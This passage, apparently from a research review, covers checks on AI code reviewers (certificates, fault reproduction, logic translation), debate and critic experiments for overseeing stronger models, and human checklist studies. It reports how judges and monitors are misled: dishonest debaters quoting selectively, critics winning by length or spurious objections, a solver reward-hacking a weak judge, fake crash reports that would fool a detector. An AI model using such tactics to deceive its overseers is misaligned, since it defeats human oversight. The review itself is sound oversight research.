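The last column shows rounded averages over three runs. A missing verdict counts as an error, so a few of these errors may be runs that ended without an answer.

GLM-5 approved almost every patch without the gate. Adding the gate led it to catch about 18 more bad patches and wrongly reject about 8 more good ones. Its threshold $c$ fell from 1.27 to 0.53, a large shift towards rejection. Its discrimination $d'$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, but with only 64 patches of each kind, that could easily be chance. For Opus 4.8, $d'$ fell slightly, from 1.42 to 1.23, and He and colleagues claim no effect for that model. The fourth model, Qwen3-Next-80B, had usually failed to reach any verdict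 as a plain agent, so it improved largely by finishing the task.

The threshold shift is still worth having, since a reviewer that approves 54 of 64 bad patches is of little use. But He and colleagues did not test whether simply telling the reviewer to be stricter would have a similar effect with fewer resources.

He and colleagues did rule out extra steps as an explanation, because Agentic Interpretation's score stayed the same when they limited it to the number of turns the plain agent had used. Ugare and Chandra's study lacks this control. However, He and colleagues ran the plain agent and the certificate without a gate only once for each model and set of patches, so they treat their comparisons as rankings without statistical support.

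The gate did little for most models on a harder set of 200 patches, which paired a successful attempt at a task with a failed attempt by the same agent. GLM-5's accuracy went from 48.5% to 50.7%, which is close to chance. Opus 4.8 improved from 65.5% to 71.0%. However, the researchers had added a duty to check tests that demand an exactly equal result, and they knew this benchmark when they chose it. They say the gain needs confirmation on new patches.

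### Separating the parts of the system

Agentic Interpretation differs from Ugare and Chandra's method in several ways, so He and colleagues built an intermediate version. It used Ugare and Chandra's certificate unchanged and had no gate, but the software stored the model's records and reminded the model of what was missing. These are GLM-5's F1 scores on the 128 patches.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
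| Ugare and Chandra's certificate | 0.268 |
| The same certificate, with stored records and reminders | 0.301 |
| New certificate and gate, without the extra duties on approval | 0.383 |
| Full system | 0.543 |

Stored records and reminders made almost no difference, given that the second score varied by about 0.05 between runs. The new certificate and the gate together added 0.08. Both changed at once, so this comparison can't show whether the gain came from better questions or from the power to refuse a verdict.

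The largest increase came with the full system, which added the extra duties on approval and also cleared raw search results from the model's view once the model had recorded what it needed. If the duties caused the increase, the second derivation may have led the model to discover failures it had missed, or approval may have become so laborious that the model gave up on it more often. False rejections also rose, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

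The results were different when GLM-5 had to locate the lines behind a failing test. Stored records and reminders alone cut the number of irrelevant lines a developer would have to read from 71.0 to 19.8, and the new certificate and gate reduced it only slightly more, to 17.2. That task has no approve or reject decision, so a threshold shift can't explain the gain. Persistent notes apparently help a model search a large project, even if they don't help it decide whether to approve a patch.

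### When the software runs the program

In another experiment, He and colleagues let the agent run code and tested the witnessed grade. They started with warnings from static analyzers, programs that look for likely faults in code without running it. The analyzers had flagged 475 places in Java projects where a program might try to use an object that doesn't exist. This error, called a null dereference, usually crashes the program.

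GLM-5 had to write a small program that caused the crash. The software then ran the program in an isolated environment and accepted it only if the crash began at the flagged line. The agent reproduced 293 of the 475 suspected faults (62%). A second agent, with the same model and test for success but an ordinary command line instead of the certificate, reproduced 253 (53%) and cost more, at $8.83 per warning compared with $3.66. For 117 suspected leaks, where a program fails to close a file, the two agents had similar results, with 62 and 58.

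The warnings came without labels, so a further test used 142 pairs of programs from Juliet, a public collection in which each faulty program has a repaired counterpart. The system reproduced the fault in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones. The agent did submit attempts for 138 of the repaired programs, but every attempt failed when the software ran it.

This is a much stronger result than the patch experiments produced, because the reviewer's opinion no longer decides the outcome. It also shows what such a check can't do:

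- The crash has to occur at the right place, but the agent's program may call an internal function in a way that no real user could.
- Two fake crash reports that He and colleagues wrote by hand would have fooled the crash detector by itself, although no agent submitted one.
- If the agent fails within its limit of 12 attempts, the system reports only that it found no witness. It never declares the warning false.

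### What the checks establish

Agentic Interpretation uses three kinds of check, and they support very different conclusions.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cited line exists | The reference is real | The line may not support the claim |
| The recorded fields agree | The verdict fits the model's own record | The record may be false |
| The software reproduced the fault | The fault occurs with this input | Real users may have no way to trigger it |

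Only reproduction tests the claim about the code. The approval that cited line 12 of login.py would pass the other two checks if the reviewer also recorded every test as a success.

The patch experiments have another limitation for safety, because they count a patch as good if it passes its tests. If the invoice site has no test in which one customer requests another's invoice, the change that deletes the ownership check may pass every test, and these benchmarks would then count a reviewer's approval as correct.

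A system can check more of the record without running the program. Hu and colleagues, who had found many unsupported explanations behind correct verdicts, built VERA to find flaws in how C programs manage memory. The model lists each piece of memory, every operation that reserves, releases or uses it, and its state after each one. Software then parses the code and looks for listed operations that don't exist, operations the model left out, and state changes that no operation would cause. Separate calls to an AI model check the parts that need interpretation, such as whether anything in the code supports an assumption.

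Their example is a function that uses memory after releasing it. A comment beside an earlier call describes it as removing the entry, but the call only removes the entry from an index. The model relied on this outdated comment, treated the memory as already released, and reported the flaw at the next line. Its verdict was right, but it missed the actual release and the faulty line after it. An AI judge that read the free-form explanation also relied on the comment. The mistake is visible in the structured record, which lists a release that the code doesn't contain and omits two real releases.

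VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that AI judges of free-form explanations had missed. These errors were as common when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. Because VERA works on an excerpt of a program, it can flag a claim about a function whose code lies outside the excerpt as unverifiable, but can't determine whether the claim is true.

How much a check on cited code can catch depends on the kinds of mistakes models make. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao had a model predict the output of short Python programs and examined the claims in its reasoning. All 337 claims about the structure of the programs were correct, so a checker for such claims would have found no errors. When the same model reviewed C functions, it described individual lines accurately in almost every case, but it overlooked some details and misjudged the importance of others. Software that looks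 up citations can't detect omissions, whereas VERA can, at least for the memory operations it is designed to find.

Many evaluations require citations without measuring what they add. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) required an AI judge to cite the lines behind each cryptographic flaw it reported. The judge was right on about 86% of a sample that experts had reviewed. *CIPHER* didn't test the judge without this requirement, so the figure can't show whether citing lines helped.

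### Translating explanations into logic

Turning the record into formal logic allows a stricter check of whether a verdict fits it. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had a model explain its answer to a question about code, then used another model call to translate the explanation into Datalog, a language of facts and rules. A fact might be that a variable has no value at line 375, or that its value reaches line 2538. Ordinary software then checked whether the conclusion followed.

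For an explanation to be correct, two things must hold:

$$\text{code} \Rightarrow \text{claims} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{claims} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion}$$

Sistla and colleagues check only whether the model's reasoning is consistent, and leave checking its claims about the code to future work. An explanation can therefore pass if the model misreads the code but reasons consistently from the misreading. The method rigorously checks that the fields agree with each other, but not that they are accurate.

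The first test covered 20 known bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The model explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The software confirmed 36 of those, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. Most failures occurred because the model left out facts when it translated its own explanation.

The other test asked whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The model was wrong on 8 of 20 pairs, and the software contradicted it on 6 of those 8. In one pair, the first version of a loop checks that it has not reached the end of a text before reading a character. The second version reads before checking, so it can read beyond the end. The model called the two versions equivalent, but the software could derive the difference from the model's own facts about which operation depended on which check.

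The software leaned strongly towards "different" because it assumes that functions with different names behave differently unless the facts show otherwise. It identified all 12 pairs that differed but only 3 of the 8 equivalent ones, whereas the model identified 6 of each. The software was right on 15 of the 20 pairs and the model on 12, but Sistla and colleagues picked the pairs by hand and chose 15 of them because their method could represent the code.

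Formal analysis can also support dismissing a warning, which reproducing faults can't do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that examines warnings about large programs such as the Linux kernel. Analyzing the whole kernel precisely is impractical, so a model writes a small program that reconstructs the code around the warning. A formal analyzer then tries to prove that the reported error can't occur in that small program.

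The proof would be worthless if the small program left out the situation that causes the error. EVIDENT therefore compares the program with the path the original detector predicted the faulty value would take. It dismisses the warning only if this comparison succeeds and the analyzer rules out the error. The model supplies the setting but does not determine the verdict. A dismissal covers only one suspected error, so it does not show that a whole change is safe.

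### Weighing several explanations

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) relied on the model to assess its own reasoning. They asked it several times whether an analyzer's warning was a real bug or a false alarm. In one method they checked whether the verdicts agreed, and in the other they showed the model the reasoning from every run and had it evaluate the explanations before choosing a verdict.

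On three collections of test programs, three mid-sized models flagged at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms. Together, these minimums give a $d'$ of about 3.7, so the models were good at telling bugs from false alarms. It is less clear how much weighing the explanations contributed, because agreement between runs was enough to reach these figures on two collections, while the third needed both methods. An alert also counted as flagged if the tool marked it as needing a person's attention, which may have made the 98% easier to reach.

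One of the collections was Juliet, and a model could often identify a Juliet program even after the researchers had removed identifying details. They therefore base their general conclusions mainly on another collection, whose warnings they had labeled themselves without publishing the labels. Recognizing a program matters less for He and colleagues' Juliet result, because the agent still has to make the program crash.

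Klieber and colleagues also asked a model to write programs that trigger the suspected bugs. A validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that a reproduced fault is strong evidence.

### Persuasive text remains untested

None of these studies added persuasive text, so they only show how reviewers perform when nobody is trying to influence them. They did not test whether a certificate or a gate would protect reviewers from rhetoric.

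A certificate could help by making the reviewer read the code, as it did with Django's `format`. But it could also make a false claim look credible. Suppose the developer of the invoice change writes that line 12 of login.py already restricts access, which makes the deleted check redundant. The reviewer could copy this into its certificate as a premise, and the software would confirm that line 12 exists and that the conclusion fits the premise. Liu and Gao's false assurances, which also cited real lines, lowered detection in much the same way. Running the reviewer several times might not help, since the same false claim could lead every run to the same wrong verdict.

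VERA's outdated comment is the closest these studies come to testing text written to mislead. Nobody wrote the comment to persuade, but it misled both the model and the judge, and a check against the code exposed it. Such a check may catch deliberate attempts on some subjects but not others. VERA can establish that a call doesn't release memory, but it has no rule for who may see an invoice.

Persuasive wording has the least influence on reproduction, because no description of the change affects what the site returns when Ann requests Ben's invoice. The description could still affect whether the agent thinks of sending that request. An agent that believes the login check is sufficient may make all 12 attempts without logging in, fail each time, and truthfully report that it found no witness.

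## Debate experiments with verified quotes and critics

An agent that concludes the login check protects the invoices may never send a request as a logged-in customer, and if it works alone, nobody will correct it. In a debate, an opponent can point out that Ann is logged in. Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, using debaters that have more information than the judge or are more capable.

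### Quotations that software has checked

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two AI debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Over three rounds, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge read the arguments but not the story.

The debaters could quote the story. Ordinary software compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified only if it matched. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A verified quotation counts as "cited" on the scale of evidence described earlier.

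For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with no information and one with the text. The single adviser is a weak comparison for debate, because a debate judge always hears someone defend the right answer, while a single adviser may argue for the wrong one.

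Khan and colleagues also tested the quotations and the arguments separately. AI judges did best when the debaters could only quote, worse when they could also argue, and worst when they could argue but not quote. On balance, therefore, the checked quotations helped the debater with the right answer, while the arguments helped its opponent. Without checked quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell.

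AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite the instructions. Software that blocked any quotation that didn't match the source would avoid this problem.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. Judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate when a single adviser argued without an opponent.

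### True quotations that mislead

Suppose the question is whether a captain trusts the ship's pilot. Early in the story the captain says "I would fly anywhere with you", but later secretly locks the pilot out of the controls. A debater can quote the first passage and leave out the second. The software will verify the quotation, just as it would confirm that line 12 of login.py exists. Somebody who knows the rest of the story has to supply the missing passage to correct the impression, and an adviser defending the wrong answer has no reason to do so.

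This kind of omission caused many of the mistakes in an earlier study with skilled human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that when judges consulted a single adviser, 52% of their mistakes came from failing to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In debates, the honest debater could have used the evidence better in 46% of the mistakes. Rhetoric and style accounted for only 8% of mistakes in either format.

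Khan and colleagues saw the same weakness in AI debaters. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. An opponent therefore protects the judge from selective evidence only if it is good at finding what the other side left out.

### Judges who can already see the evidence

Hiding the story from the judge makes debate look more useful than it might be in code review, where the judge can usually open the file that contains `find_invoice`. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine sets of questions and hid nothing from the judge in most of them. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

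On the three sets with a hidden article, the results resembled Khan's. Debate beat both the single adviser and the judge's unaided answer, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did even better when it read the article.

When debaters and judge had the same information, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, debate still beat the single adviser but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Among the judges, GPT-3.5 improved with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Khan's result came more from checking quotations than from arguing, and they doubt that such a convenient check will exist when people oversee much stronger AI systems.

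They also examined 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

In a further comparison, the adviser argued for the answer it believed, and judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and a little worse at accepting right ones. The opponent therefore seems to have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as making them harder to convince. Adding an opponent didn't always raise overall accuracy, because the models chose the right answer 71% to 88% of the time, and a judge that simply agreed with them would usually be right.

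### Contested factual claims

People may be harder to correct when they already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one adviser. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite, and the adviser again took a random side.

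Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with the adviser. Debate's advantage was clearest among people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of adviser sessions. The final difference for skeptical people was under five points and could be due to chance.

A lone adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the person was right. In those 140 sessions, about half the people gave up their correct answer. A debate makes this less likely because one debater defends the answer the person started with.

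Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with little-known scientific and technological topics. The debaters had no privileged access to the answers, and each person got only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. The evidence that they recognized the better argument is therefore mostly the rise from 50% to 57.6%.

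AI judges started with far fewer errors to correct, and their results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to code review, and *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same authors, gives a shorter account. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competition problem or answered a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. A copy of the same model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

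The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The critic could choose whether to agree with the answer, and it lost if it disagreed with one that the judge accepted. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. Hidden tests or the known solution grid determined who was right.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct answers and for recognizing wrong ones. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with the proposer alone to the result with the full debate, and the errors are percentages of all answers judged.

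| Proposer and critic / judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
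| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

In the first three pairings, debate cut false acceptances without adding false rejections, which a threshold shift can't do. Based on the published counts for the first pairing, the judge's rejection rate rose from about 39% to 67% for wrong answers and stayed near 5% for right ones. By the earlier formulas, $d'$ increased from about 1.4 to 2.1. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference.

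Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and that message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Giving the judge more to read was not enough, since a second independent proposer defending its own answer did not help one Qwen judge and made the other worse.

Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds, and Khan's AI judges did best after one or two. In the theory of debate, replies let a limited judge settle harder problems. None of these experiments has shown that advantage, perhaps because a judge can check a single objection to a short program without hearing a reply. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals could still be useful for training.

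### A claim to verify or testimony to weigh

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critique as a claim to verify. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges often summarized what each side had said and decided whom to believe, without working through the program themselves.

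In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points. Each point's count includes itself and every point below it, and the counts must add up to a given number $s$. The program treated a tree with $n$ points as possible whenever $s$ was at least $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the top one.

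Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement, produced a table of ticks and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and traced the program with $n=3$ and $s=3$. The program reported success but built a tree whose total was 5, so the judge rejected it. The judge didn't have to solve the problem because the critic had told it what to check.

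In one failed case, a program should have printed 1 when its input was 0, but it printed 4. The critic named that input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge answered with a table that wrongly listed a special rule for 0 and an output of 1. A glance at the code would have shown that no such rule existed. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues measured how common this was by having an AI model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges checked in 88% to 100% of cases with only a proposer and 91% to 100% in full debates. But when a critic joined, the rate fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. So a critic can make a judge less careful. No person checked these labels, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large to come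 from small labeling errors.

The explanation is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less, so it is unclear which mattered more. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the stronger 122B model, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the 122B model was already a much better judge without a critic.

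The critics also objected to correct answers, in 3% to 11% of the code cases but in less than 2% of the puzzles. In one code case, the critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and concluded that the program failed. It repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step, and a trace like this is easy to believe if nobody runs the program.

### Requiring the judge to find a failing input

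The original instructions for judging code included a mechanism requirement. The judge could reject a program only with a concrete input and a trace showing the wrong output. It was also instructed to check an example itself, distrust the proposer's defense, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt.

Elasky and colleagues removed all of these instructions together and reran the judges. The 35B Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose by more than 8 points without a critic but barely changed with one. The larger Qwen judge was almost unaffected, while gpt-oss-20B did worse in every format, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required form.

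The researchers had suspected that the judge's instructions were at fault after reading cases in which the judge invented a bug to satisfy them. In one, the judge claimed that a program would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line just before the supposed bug prevented that. The judge overruled both the proposer and the critic, who had described the program correctly.

They conclude that the instructions led the smaller judge to reject too many correct programs. Their error counts suggest this is only part of the explanation. With the original instructions, a judge that saw only the answer wrongly rejected 4.7% of programs and wrongly accepted 17.0%. Eliminating every false rejection would have raised its macro-F1 from 0.66 to about 0.71, but the simpler instructions raised it to 0.75. The judge must therefore have accepted fewer wrong programs as well. That fits the earlier argument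 that requiring proof for rejection makes false acceptances more likely, although the experiment can't separate the effect of this requirement from the effects of the other instructions.

For this judge, it worked better to have another model supply the objection than to demand one from the judge itself.

### When a few checks made debate worse

In a small 2026 experiment, judges did worse when they could check a few facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, with one copy arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the worlds, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

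| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Two kinds of mistake explain most of the verdicts that became wrong. The larger judge more often picked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and received a wrong answer from the checking model. For example, one check was whether the text stated that somebody had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the right answer was "not addressed". The checking model returned "no", and the judge then distrusted the honest debater.

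The smaller judge more often picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater to check. The checking model confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the whole argument.

The harm therefore arose when the judge could check only a few statements, chose them badly or relied on a checker that made mistakes. Khan's software, by contrast, compared every marked quotation with the text and didn't have to interpret anything. The 70B judge also had little room to improve, because it was right 98% of the time without any checks.

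The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that more checking solves the problem, because it comes from only 39 debates. If the true failure rate were still 5.3%, a sample that small would contain no failures about one time in eight.

### An opponent with a reason to attack

The critics in the code and puzzle experiment could agree with the proposer. A stricter form of debate rewards the critic only for defeating the answer, which gives it a reason to attack whatever mechanism the other side names. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this form to train a model that both wrote and criticized solutions to mathematics problems. A weaker, fixed judge decided whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

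When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, it gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The critic's larger benefit was keeping accuracy from falling as training continued, which matters when nobody has an answer key to show when to stop.

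But giving a critic a reason to attack also gives it a reason to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every case, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

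An opponent scrutinizes the mechanism that the reviewer is required to name, which a reviewer working alone has little reason to do. If the reviewer approves the invoice change because of the login check, the opponent gains by showing that the check doesn't stop Ann. But the judge still has to open `find_invoice`, or have someone send Ann's request, because an opponent rewarded for winning would raise that objection whether or not it was true.

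## Studies of checklists and explanation in people

Software companies have held structured inspections since the 1970s, and hospitals around the world have adopted surgical checklists since the late 2000s. Both require people to consider specifics before making a decision, as a mechanism requirement does for an AI reviewer. A person can tick "yes" on a checklist without looking at anything, but people find it harder to bluff, at least to themselves, when they have to explain step by step how something works.

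### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items concern drugs and equipment, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour. Others concern communication within the team, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon describe the expected blood loss and any critical steps.

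*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the checklist's introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients from before the change with 3,955 from after it. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The study had no comparison group. Haynes and colleagues couldn't assign the checklist to some operating rooms at random, because staff would have carried the new habits into the others. Anything else that changed at these hospitals during the year could have contributed to the results, including the staff's knowledge that researchers were counting complications. The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, so the observer's presence probably doesn't explain them, but staff may still have acted differently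 because they knew complications were being counted.

Results from individual hospitals make it even harder to say what the checklist did. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as counting the sponges and confirming the patient's identity. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so better completion of those steps can't explain the fall. At another, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, while surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. There, the checklist seems to have worked as a reminder to do something doctors already knew was effective.

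Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) reported a much less encouraging result in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They used health records from 101 hospitals, covering about 215,000 operations, to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a reduction of up to a fifth, but not with the near-halving of deaths at the eight hospitals.

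The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. In the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, one of them in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. The clear reduction was in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate and probably had less room to improve.

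The eight hospitals had also agreed to take part. Each had a local project leader, support from its administration and staff training, and none had previously held formal team briefings. The Ontario study covered nearly the whole province, including hospitals whose staff may have had little interest in the checklist, so it is better evidence of what happens when an authority tells everyone to use one.

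Other studies have produced similarly mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) reviewed 25 studies. In one, which covered almost 7,000 American patients, infections after bowel surgery fell by half while the overall infection rate barely changed. That study compared seven types of surgery, so the one large improvement may be due to chance. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies, none of them randomized. Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not significantly.

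### A completed form and a completed check

Ontario's hospitals reported that their staff used the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but a completed checklist doesn't show that the steps were done, because staff can tick every box after the patient has left. When Haynes and colleagues recorded what teams did, only 56.7% of patients received all six safety steps, up from 34.2%, even with trained data collectors on site.

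Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed there because teams hadn't really used it. His explanation is plausible but hard to test from hospital records. It can also become an excuse, because if researchers blame every failure on poor compliance, no result can count against the checklist. To settle the question, they would have to observe how teams use the checklist and relate that to patient outcomes.

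Some of the checklist's developers have accepted that the form alone is not enough. In *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), a group that includes Haynes, write that results across whole populations have been uneven and that effective use requires surgical teams to change their behavior. They offered South Carolina's hospitals a twelve-part program to bring about that change.

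A completed certificate doesn't show that an AI reviewer looked, either.

### Reading for one kind of fault

Software inspection is a closer comparison, because inspectors, like AI reviewers, read a document to look for faults. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested three ways of reading with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

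Participants worked in teams of three on two specifications, documents that state what a program must do. One was for a water-level monitoring system and had 42 known faults, and the other was for a car's cruise control and had 26. Each person read alone for up to two hours, then met with the rest of the team to compile a list of faults.

Some teams received only a description of the types of fault. Others also received a checklist of general questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member received a different "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault. One person looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. A scenario could require the reader to identify a function that uses a given piece of data, which the reader could do only by finding that function in the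 document.

These are the average shares of known faults that the teams found, calculated from the published result for each inspection.

| | No method | General checklist | One class of fault each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professional teams | 25% | 16% | 38% |

The general checklist did not help either group, and among the professionals it did significantly worse than no method. The teams with scenarios found the most faults, although the researchers estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of those the checklist covered.

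The professional results rest on only four inspections for each method. Teams that used scenarios in the first round had to keep using them in the second because they couldn't unlearn the procedures, so the researchers could not rule out that those teams were more able. The detection rates count only real faults, so they can't show whether readers with scenarios raised more false alarms.

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), an independent replication using the original materials, found no evidence that scenarios worked better. Lanubile and Visaggio mention differences in culture and skills as obstacles to applying the materials, but their results at least show that the benefit doesn't always appear.

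Scenarios give reviewers a narrow responsibility and a procedure for carrying it out. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) later tested the effect of the procedure separately by giving 43 graduate students either scenarios or focused checklists. Both asked the students to read from a particular perspective, but only the scenarios included a procedure for doing so. The procedure made no detectable difference to how many defects the students found or how efficiently they worked, and the students preferred the checklists. If scenarios did help in the earlier experiments, the narrow responsibility may have mattered more than the procedure.

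The professionals' team meetings did not improve detection overall, though people often expect discussion to help a review. The meetings uncovered 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but lost 6.7% that somebody had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked some readers out of faults they had correctly identified. Readers may also have forgotten a fault or been unable to reconstruct it. Lanubile and Visaggio also found that meetings did not improve detection.

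### Security checklists in code review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a checklist helps people find security flaws in code. The 150 participants, mostly working software engineers, reviewed a 160-line Java change that let users register for a website. It had two planted flaws. If a database request failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

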